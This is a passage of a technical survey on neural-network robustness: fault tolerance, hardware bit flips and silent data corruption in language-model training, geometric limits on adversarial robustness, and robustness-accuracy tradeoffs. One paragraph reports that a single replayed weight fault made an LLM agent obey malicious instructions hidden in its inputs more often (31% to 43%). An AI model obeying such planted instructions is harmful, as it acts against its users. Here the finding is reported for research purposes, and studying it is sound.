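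The formula for several layers replaces each layer's largest weight with its mean in the same way. This can fail when large weights lie on the same path. Suppose the neurons are ReLUs with slope 1 and every neuron in layer 1 outputs 1. Layer 2 has ten neurons, one with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and nine with weights of 0. If any one neuron in layer 1 crashes, the output falls by 1. Both mean weights are 0.1, so the formula gives $0.1\times10\times0.1=0.1$, which is ten times too small. A valid average has to multiply the weights along each path before averaging.

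Their most thorough test used a single hidden layer, so it could not have revealed this problem. They trained a 48-neuron network on MNIST and tried every set of up to five crashes on 60,000 images, which took about $10^{11}$ runs over two months. The measured average error stayed below the estimate.

The average error also doesn't show how much the error varies from one set of crashes to another. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, compared two designs in which each of $n$ neurons outputs 1 and crashes independently with a small probability $p$. If the output is the average of all the neurons, the variance of the error is about $p/n$. If the output depends on only one neuron, the variance is about $p$ regardless of $n$. For $p=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard deviation is about 0.001 in the first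 design and 0.03 in the second, although crashes lower the output by 0.001 on average in both. They proved that the variance falls like $1/n$ for smooth networks in which neighbouring neurons compute similar functions. For general networks, even approximating the average error to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

### Hardware faults in large networks

Most large networks run on ordinary processors, where no single device corresponds to a neuron. A hardware fault there typically flips bits in a stored weight or an intermediate result, and computer arithmetic barely limits the resulting error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

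Most flips do much less damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during the matrix multiplications of a small language model in training, at rates well above those seen in practice. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the final loss. Nearly all the harm came from faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

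In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one bit flip per run into three trained language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on mathematics and programming. Faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did more harm than earlier faults, because later layers partly corrected the early errors. By contrast, the propagated-error bound is larger for earlier faults whenever its factor per layer exceeds 1, because it assumes that every layer amplifies an error as much as its largest weight and steepest slope permit.

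Silent data corruption, in which faults produce wrong results without warning, is a practical problem in large training runs. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to such faults in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two. They also trained models on 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. On each of 13 of these machines, an average of no more than about 0.016% of the compared values were wrong, but a few were wrong by enormous factors. The error in the gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length. Even so, the weights drifted away from those of a model trained on healthy machines, and on some machines the loss jumped during fine-tuning.

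The immediate change in output is a poor guide to lasting harm in training. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into two small language models and compared the largest rise in loss with the rise that remained at the end. Many faults caused a large rise in loss that later training steps reversed. Among faults in the forward pass, the most lasting damage came from those in the computations that determine which earlier words the model attends to, although these faults barely changed the loss at first.

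Random tests can also miss rare but severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit flips in a 125-million-parameter language model left it close to normal in most of 500 trials but ruined its predictions in 26. A single flipped bit caused some of these collapses. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure in models of 27 to 30 billion parameters that use software tools to carry out tasks. On average, random faults in single weights barely changed how often the models obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But one fault, replayed on every task, raised the success rate of such attacks on one model from 31% to 43% without lowering its performance on the ordinary tasks.

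Defective chips can be hard to find for a similar reason. According to *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of production training at ByteDance, many chips pass general stress tests but then fail on particular training data. ByteDance's engineers therefore look for the defective chip by replaying the exact computation and data that led to the failure.

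## High-dimensional geometry as a limit on every classifier

Lipschitz bounds and verifiers apply to particular networks, so a better network might not have the limits they reveal. Theorists have also asked whether, for every classifier, the geometry of a high-dimensional input space puts almost every input close to a misclassified one. If it does, no training method can produce a robust classifier for that data.

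### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. If any one coordinate is called the height, the equator is the set of points with height zero. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, 10% of the surface has a height between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 99.8% in 1,000 dimensions. Because the sphere is the same in every direction, nearly all of its points lie close to any given equator.

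A half-sphere therefore has to grow only a little to cover almost everything. Write $A_r$ for the expansion of a set $A$, which contains every point within distance $r$ of $A$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a classical theorem that no set covering at least half the sphere grows more slowly than a half-sphere, whose expansion covers at least

$$1-\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)r^2/2}$$

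of the sphere. Here $r$ is a distance along the surface. The straight-line distance is never longer, so the bound also holds for ℓ2 changes. Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure. (Isoperimetry, a related property of smooth functions, matters for how large a robust network must be.)

### From a small error set to an error near most inputs

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Let $E$ be the misclassified inputs. If an adversary succeeds by moving an input into $E$, the robust error is the probability of $E_r$, the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $E$. The robust error therefore depends on how fast $E_r$ grows with $r$.

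The half-sphere bound doesn't apply to $E$ directly, because $E$ is much smaller than half the sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, therefore apply concentration twice. They choose $r_1$ so that every set covering half the sphere expands to more than 99% of it. If $E_{r_1}$ covered less than half the sphere, the remaining points, $S$, would cover more than half, so the expansion of $S$ would exceed 99% and would have to overlap $E$. Some point of $S$ would then lie within $r_1$ of an error, but $S$ contains only points farther than $r_1$ from every error. So $E_{r_1}$ covers at least half the sphere, and expanding it by $r_1$ again covers more than 99%.

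For $d=1{,}000$ and an error rate of 1%, setting $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-999r^2/2}$ equal to 0.01 gives $r=0.091$. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within about 0.091 of an error, and 99% lie within about 0.18. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The true distances to an error are even shorter, because a round cap expands more slowly than any other set of the same size, and a 1% cap reaches half the sphere at about 0.074 and 99% of it at about 0.147.

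Reducing the error rate helps little. If the error falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance at which the cap reaches half the sphere only doubles, to 0.15.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) on a task with known true labels. They drew inputs from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons, on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. A search that moved points along their own sphere, which never changes the true label, still found errors close to correctly classified points.

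If a classifier labels ten million points on the inner sphere correctly, its error rate there is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, half the points would lie within about 0.22 of an error, even if the errors were arranged so that the region around them grew as slowly as possible. At one error in a trillion, the distance would be about 0.31. A classifier could therefore make no mistakes on the largest feasible test set and still have an error close to almost every input.

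The experiment also shows a gap in the argument, because the theorem restricts only classifiers that make some errors. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no errors on this task and withstands every change shorter than 0.15. Gilmer's team found that the error sets of their trained networks grew almost as slowly as possible for their size, so on this task the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

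### Theorems for other kinds of data

Nobody's photographs lie uniformly on a sphere. Later theorems replace the sphere with broader assumptions about the data.

Mahloujifar and colleagues assume only that every set of probability one half expands quickly as nearby points are added. In a normal Lévy family, at most a fraction $k_1e^{-k_2r^2d}$ of inputs lie farther than $r$ from such a set, where $d$ is the dimension and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The sphere, the cube and the Gaussian distribution all meet this condition when suitably scaled. If a classifier's error rate stays fixed as $d$ grows, most inputs are within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of an input it misclassifies.

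Their result also covers inputs with independent coordinates, where the adversary's limit is the number of coordinates changed. From an error set of probability $\mu$, all but a share $e^{-b^2/d}/\mu$ of the inputs lie within $b$ changed coordinates. With $d=3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, and 1% error, changing 169 coordinates is enough for 99% of inputs. That is 5.5% of the coordinates. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. (The same inequality, with training examples in place of coordinates, gives a bound on poisoning.)

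Dohmatob (2019), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that the inputs of each class satisfy a transport inequality. This condition limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into another one that differs from it by a given amount. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate satisfies it. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the class, let $r_0=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$. For any radius $r$ above $r_0$, its robust accuracy on that class is at most

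$$e^{-(r-r_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With 1% error, $r_0$ is about $3\sigma$, and robust accuracy falls to 1% or less when perturbations can reach about $6\sigma$. A typical Gaussian input in 3,072 dimensions has length $55\sigma$, so a perturbation of that size is about a ninth of the input's length.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi et al., 2018) also proves an explicit bound for images generated from random Gaussian numbers. If no class has more than half the probability, then a change of length $r$ to those numbers can alter the classifier's answer for at least $1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-r^2/2}$ of the images. At $r=3$ that is 98.6%, and the image itself moves by at most $3L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map that generates it.

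Shafahi and colleagues allow any distribution on the cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, as long as its density is bounded. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where 1 is the density of uniform noise. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half the cube, then at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

of the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance $r$ of a different answer. For uniform noise and $r=0.5$, this is 93%.

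The cube gives much weaker guarantees against ℓ∞ changes. For example, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 expands the half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5 from 50% of the volume to only 53%, in any dimension.

These theorems prove that a harmful input exists nearby, but an attacker may not be able to find it. Shafahi and colleagues list this computational difficulty as one possible way around the limit. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory on this distinction, with separate measures of how much data lies near a failure and how well a particular attack reaches it.

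### Real mistakes and changed answers

The theorems also use different definitions of an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues, like Gilmer's team, compare the classifier's answer on the changed input with that input's true label. Shafahi's team compares it with the original input's true label, and Fawzi's team compares it with the classifier's answer on the original input.

The choice of definition can greatly change the robust error. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the true label is the side of the equator an input is on, and the classifier always gives the true label. If only real mistakes count, its robust error is zero at every radius. If a changed answer counts, its robust error is 99% at $r=0.082$, because 99% of inputs are that close to the equator, and so to the other class.

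The definitions nearly agree on photographs at small radii, which is evidence against the theorems' assumptions about the data. If a class has half the probability and the data are concentrated at radius $r$, then nearly every input of the other classes lies within $r$ of an image that truly belongs to that class. A change of size at most $r$ could then alter the true label of nearly all those inputs. So either changes of the size usually studied can turn cats into dogs, or the distribution of photographs is not concentrated between classes at those radii. It could still be concentrated within a class, so that even a few misclassified cats lie close to most other cats.

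### Data that fill little of the space

The guarantee in Shafahi's theorem depends heavily on the data's density $U$. At $r=0.5$, the theorem guarantees nothing once $U$ exceeds about 15. If the images of a class filled a cube with half the full range in each of 3,072 coordinates, their density would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $r$ reached about 18. Real classes are far less varied than that, so their densities are even higher. For comparison, the usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5, and opposite corners of the full cube are 55 apart.

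Real images may lie on a surface with no volume, which makes $U$ infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a little random noise to every pixel and apply the theorem to the noisy images. This makes the density finite but still very large. A single CIFAR-10 image with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel has a density of about $16^{3072}$.

Shafahi's team also showed that high dimension alone does not cause this vulnerability. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels multiplies the dimension by $b^2$, but it multiplies both the ℓ2 radius at which every classifier must fail and the image's ℓ2 norm by exactly $b$, so their ratio stays the same. Their adversarially trained networks roughly followed this rule. Networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on enlarged MNIST digits of about the same dimension (3,072 against 3,136). The team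 attributes this to the greater variety of the photographs, which would lower $U$. That is plausible, but they had no way to measure $U$.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the observation about volume into a theorem. They consider data in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its surface that no allowed change leaves the ball. Let $R$ be the region that a classifier assigns to one class, and let $S$ be the part of $R$ where no ℓ2 change of length $r$ alters the answer. Expanding $S$ by $r$ must stay inside $R$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, then yields

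$$\mathrm{vol}(S)\le(1-r)^d\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\le e^{-rd}\,\mathrm{vol}(R).$$

With $r=0.1$ and $d=1{,}000$, the safe inputs occupy less than $10^{-43}$ of the region's volume. A classifier can therefore have robust error $\eta$ only if at least one class has a share $1-\eta$ of its probability inside a set this small.

Small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. If each class has all but a share $\eta$ of its probability in its own set, and at most a share $\gamma$ within $2r$ of the other classes' sets, then there is a classifier with robust error at most $\eta+\gamma$. This classifier essentially assigns to each class the points within $r$ of its set. The proof doesn't show how to learn these sets from examples.

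They illustrate this on the sphere, where Shafahi's theorem seemed most threatening. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, with its distance from $P$ uniform between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density has no upper bound at $P$, so Shafahi's theorem guarantees nothing here. In 1,000 dimensions, a classifier with its decision boundary at distance 0.75 from $P$ withstands changes of 0.5 on all but fewer than one in $10^{20}$ inputs. This is because the same geometry that makes uniform data fragile places almost the entire second class near the equator, about 1.57 from $P$.

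### Measuring concentration in image data

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real images are concentrated by looking for counterexamples. These are regions that contain as many images as a good classifier gets wrong but gain images slowly when expanded. If such a region exists, a classifier that errs only there would be robust, so concentration does not rule out a robust classifier.

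For ℓ∞ changes, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training images and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted how many held-out images fell inside the region before and after expanding it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, each of which contains all images on one side of a flat boundary. For standard Gaussian data, half-spaces are the sets that grow most slowly when expanded.

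| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Box search, before and after expansion | Half-space search, before and after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, concentration therefore does not force a classifier with about 5% ordinary error to have a robust error above about 6.3%. Results for ℓ2 changes are similar, as Mahloujifar's team found a region that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% when expanded by a radius of 0.49.

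Both searches used the same data, so their results differ because one search works better than the other. Prescott's team tested both on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. A region with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95% when every coordinate can change by one standard deviation. The half-space search found a region that grew to 26.37%, while the best region from the box search grew to 89.75%.

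The darkest 5% of photographs illustrate why image regions grow so slowly. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 shifts an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so most are too far from this region for the change to move them into it.

Trained networks did much worse than the measured limit on photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their regions with adversarially trained networks that had about the same ordinary error. On MNIST, attacks at radius 0.3 succeeded on 10.70% of images, compared with 8.28% for the region. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the figures were 52.96% and 29.21%. The MNIST network looked close to its limit, but the box search overestimates how fast regions must grow, so the true gap may be larger.

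### Errors that a real classifier would make

These measurements rule out an explanation, but they don't produce a robust classifier. No learning algorithm would misclassify exactly the darkest photographs and get everything else right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The slowest-growing error region lies on the far side of a cloud, away from the other class. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a sensible classifier would make its mistakes between the clouds.

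They therefore looked for regions where classifiers plausibly fail. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a companion dataset records the labels that multiple people gave each one. Zhang and Evans score an image's label uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 1 if another label is equally popular. It averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassify.

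Requiring the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82% for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error. The best network at the time reached 66%.

The 82% is an estimate, not a proven ceiling. The search returns the slowest-growing region it can find, and a better search could raise the estimate. Zhang and Evans searched with unions of small cubes, while the 90% appears to come from half-spaces, so the shapes rather than the labels may account for part of the eight-point difference. A future network could also make its few errors on different images.

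Ambiguous images also account for little of the shortfall in practice. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels, its measured robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

The current leader on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71%, about halfway between the earlier 66% and the estimated limit of 82%. Its ordinary error is only 6.3%, so its limit may be somewhat higher.

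## When robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to withstand larger changes to their inputs usually lose more accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this loss on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. An ordinarily trained network classified 92.20% of unaltered test images correctly. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 lowered this to 89.64%, and against changes of up to 8/255 to 79.57%.

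Even the most robust classifier for the data may have a high robust error. This is easy to confuse with a tradeoff, in which the most accurate classifier differs from the most robust one, so gaining robustness means giving up accuracy. Either can be true without the other.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits the robust error into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but some allowed change to the input makes it err. Accuracy and robustness conflict when lowering the boundary error requires raising the ordinary error. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets the user choose how to balance the two errors.

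### The lowest robust error for two classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an exact formula for the lowest possible robust error when two classes are equally likely. If two inputs from different classes are at most $2r$ apart, an adversary that can move each input by up to $r$ can change both into their midpoint. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it must misclassify at least one of the two.

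Now pair off the two classes completely, choosing the pairs so that as few as possible are more than $2r$ apart. (For continuous distributions, the pairing matches probability instead of single inputs.) Let $C_r$ be the share of pairs that are still too far apart to confuse. Each of the other pairs costs the classifier at least one error in two, so its robust error is at least $(1-C_r)/2$. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier reaches this bound:

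$$\min_f R_r(f)=\frac{1-C_r}{2}.$$

Optimal transport is the mathematics of pairing items at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of a pair is 1 if its two images are too far apart to confuse and 0 otherwise. For a finite set of images, the proof uses a classical theorem about graphs. Suppose a line joins every two images of different classes that are at most $2r$ apart. By the theorem, the largest number of joined pairs that share no image equals the smallest number of images whose removal deletes every line. A classifier can accept errors on those images and classify all the others correctly under attack.

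For example, let the inputs be single numbers, with one class Gaussian around 1 and the other around −1, both with standard deviation 0.5. An adversary can move every input by $r$ towards the other class, which shifts the centres to $1-r$ and $-(1-r)$. The best rule for telling the shifted classes apart is still to check whether the number is positive. Its error is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls more than $2(1-r)$ standard deviations below its mean:

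| Radius | Pairs too far apart ($C_r$) | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

No classifier does better than a coin toss against perturbations of radius $r=1$. The threshold at zero is optimal at every radius up to that point, and it is also the most accurate rule on unaltered inputs. Robustness therefore requires no loss of accuracy in this example, even though the lowest robust error is high.

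### When strong and weak features conflict

According to Bhagoji and colleagues, the same holds for Gaussian classes in many dimensions if the adversary's norm matches the shape of the data, as when the data spread equally in all directions and the adversary makes ℓ2 changes. An ℓ∞ adversary does not match such data. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 or −2, depending on the class, and 100 others have mean 0.2 or −0.2, all with standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ change of 0.2 can wipe out the information in the 100 weak coordinates but hardly affects the strong one.

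| Classifier | Error at $r=0$ | Error at $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (uses all coordinates) | 0.23% | 10.2% |
| Most robust at $r=0.2$ (uses only the strong one) | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the conflict is much sharper. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $q$ and $-y$ otherwise, and each of $k$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $k=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the average of all $k$ matches it 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with $r=2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have for the opposite label. The sign of their average then matches the true label only 0.13% of the time.

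No classifier can avoid this problem. Say that the weak features point to the label whose distribution they follow. When the strong feature points to the other label, let $\alpha$ be the probability that the classifier sides with the weak features. When both point to the same label, let $\beta$ be the probability that the classifier gives that answer. On unaltered data the weak features always point to the true label, so the ordinary error is

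$$e=q(1-\beta)+(1-q)(1-\alpha).$$

Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong label. The classifier sees the same kinds of input as before, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. It is now right only if it sides with the strong feature in a disagreement, or rejects the shared answer when the strong feature is wrong too. Its accuracy against this adversary is therefore

$$q(1-\alpha)+(1-q)(1-\beta)\ \le\ \frac{q}{1-q}\,e,$$

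where the inequality follows from comparing the terms one by one, given that $q$ is at least 1/2. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy then has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% on both measures.

The lowest robust error in this task is 5%, so a good robust classifier exists, but the most accurate classifier has almost no robustness. This conflict comes from the data distribution, so more training data cannot remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear method with unlimited data has over 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. The same method trained on inputs with the worst allowed changes reaches 95% on both.

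### Whether photographs behave like this

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this adversary does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, the altered weak features typically favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right label by at most 19 to one. Someone who knew the distribution perfectly would assign the altered input to the other class. The construction therefore applies to photographs only if changes of the usual size can turn an image into one that more likely belongs to another class.

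In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for such overlaps by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a selection of classes from the photograph collection ImageNet.

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Smallest distance between classes |
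|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The measurements for the last two datasets exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the radius, so the adversary cannot turn two training images of different classes into the same input. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

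Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation guarantees that perfect robustness is possible if it holds for every possible input. An image moved by at most $r$ then stays closer to its own class than to any other, as it does under the separation condition of Pal and colleagues. Yang's team concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

They acknowledge that the theorem concerns whole distributions while the measurements concern finite datasets. This gap is serious because data from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, random noise would make even the closest two inputs with opposite labels differ by about 4 in some coordinate. That is more than thirty times the 0.12 needed to rule out confusion at $r=0.06$, yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust.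 Separation between the images in a dataset shows that some classifier is perfectly robust on those images, but it is much weaker evidence about new images.

### Accuracy lost to limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation, also made by Bubeck and colleagues, that people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, but not that it can be robust and as accurate as the best networks.

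Raghunathan and colleagues showed that robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists, because the training data are limited. Their example is a linear function of three inputs. Suppose its first two weights are 1 and 0, and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, which carries no information about them. A method that picks the shortest weight vector consistent with the data sets both to 0. Now add a correctly labelled example, $(1,1,0)$. It shows that the two weights sum to 1, and the shortest solution sets both to 0.5. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, because the second weight has moved away from its correct value and multiplies the input that varies more. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight.

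Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite: adversarial training helped accuracy on small training sets (most clearly on MNIST) and hurt it on large ones. Both findings can be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak adversary, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing.

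Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images. An ordinarily trained network labels them, and a second network trains robustly on both the original and the newly labelled images. With 500,000 extra images, this raised the ordinary accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its measured robust accuracy at 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised the ordinary accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in ordinary accuracy between the two kinds of training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

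Limited data thus explain a good part of the accuracy loss. This is consistent with the small loss of RobustBench's leading model, which was trained on many extra images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the main difficulty as learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and emphasizes the amount of training data. These results do not rule out a small loss that would remain even with unlimited data.

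### More than two classes

With three or more classes, conflicts between pairs of images no longer determine the lowest robust error. Suppose three equally likely images come from different classes. If the adversary can turn all three into the same input, the lowest robust error is 2/3. If it can do this for any two of them but not all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes gets every image right half the time, and the lowest robust error is 1/2.

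Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, used a linear programme to compute the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack on a finite dataset. The programme assigns each image a probability of being classified correctly under attack and maximises the average. If the attacker can turn a group of images from different classes into the same input, their probabilities can sum to at most 1. Leaving out the constraints for larger groups makes the programme faster to solve and still gives a valid lower bound on the error. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 3, they found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including these did not change the bound they got from pairs alone.

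Related work covers continuous distributions and other measures of error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives lower bounds for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise in training. The lowest robust error can also be unstable. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three classes for which this error is 2/3 but drops to 1/3 after an arbitrarily small shift of one class.

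Trained networks are far from these bounds. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a large network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. Its error under attack was about 60% at a radius where the lowest possible error on the images was close to zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at small radii.

For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible error on the training images is zero at ℓ2 radii of 1 and 2. The best certified models that Dai and colleagues found on a leaderboard had errors of 60% and 80% at those radii. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy, and because the lowest possible error can be higher on new images than on the training images.

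At the usual ℓ∞ radius, fitting the training images is much less of a problem. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood a ten-step gradient attack on 93.45% of its training images but only 43.51% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for several robust training methods. With TRADES at its strongest robustness setting, dropout cut the gap from 42.65 to 26.49 percentage points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%.

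## How large a robust network must be

A small network may be unable to compute a robust classifier even when one exists. Classically, a model needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ training examples, since $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns usually have a solution. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit to noisy data can need about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

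### The law of robustness

The theorem concerns regression. Each label is a number between −1 and 1, the network has a single output $F(x)$, and the error is the squared difference between the two. The labels are partly random, and the noise level $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label at a given input, averaged over inputs. No function can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, so a function whose average error on a large training set is only $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has memorised some of the noise.

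There are three conditions:

1. The functions have $p$ parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and a small change to the parameters changes the output only slightly.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
3. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is positive.

With high probability over the training examples, every function in the class that fits them $\varepsilon$ below the noise level then has

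$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A function with only $n$ parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$, and keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters.

Isoperimetry means that every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is close to its mean on most inputs:

$$\Pr\big[\,|F(x)-\mathbb E F|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

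Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy this condition with a constant $c$ that does not grow with $d$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $c=L=1$, the output differs from its mean by 0.2 or more on at most about 4 in a billion inputs.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow when a coin toss decides whether each label is 1 or −1 and the function must fit the labels exactly. A function $F$ chosen before the data is drawn has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry $F(x)$ equals that label with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$.

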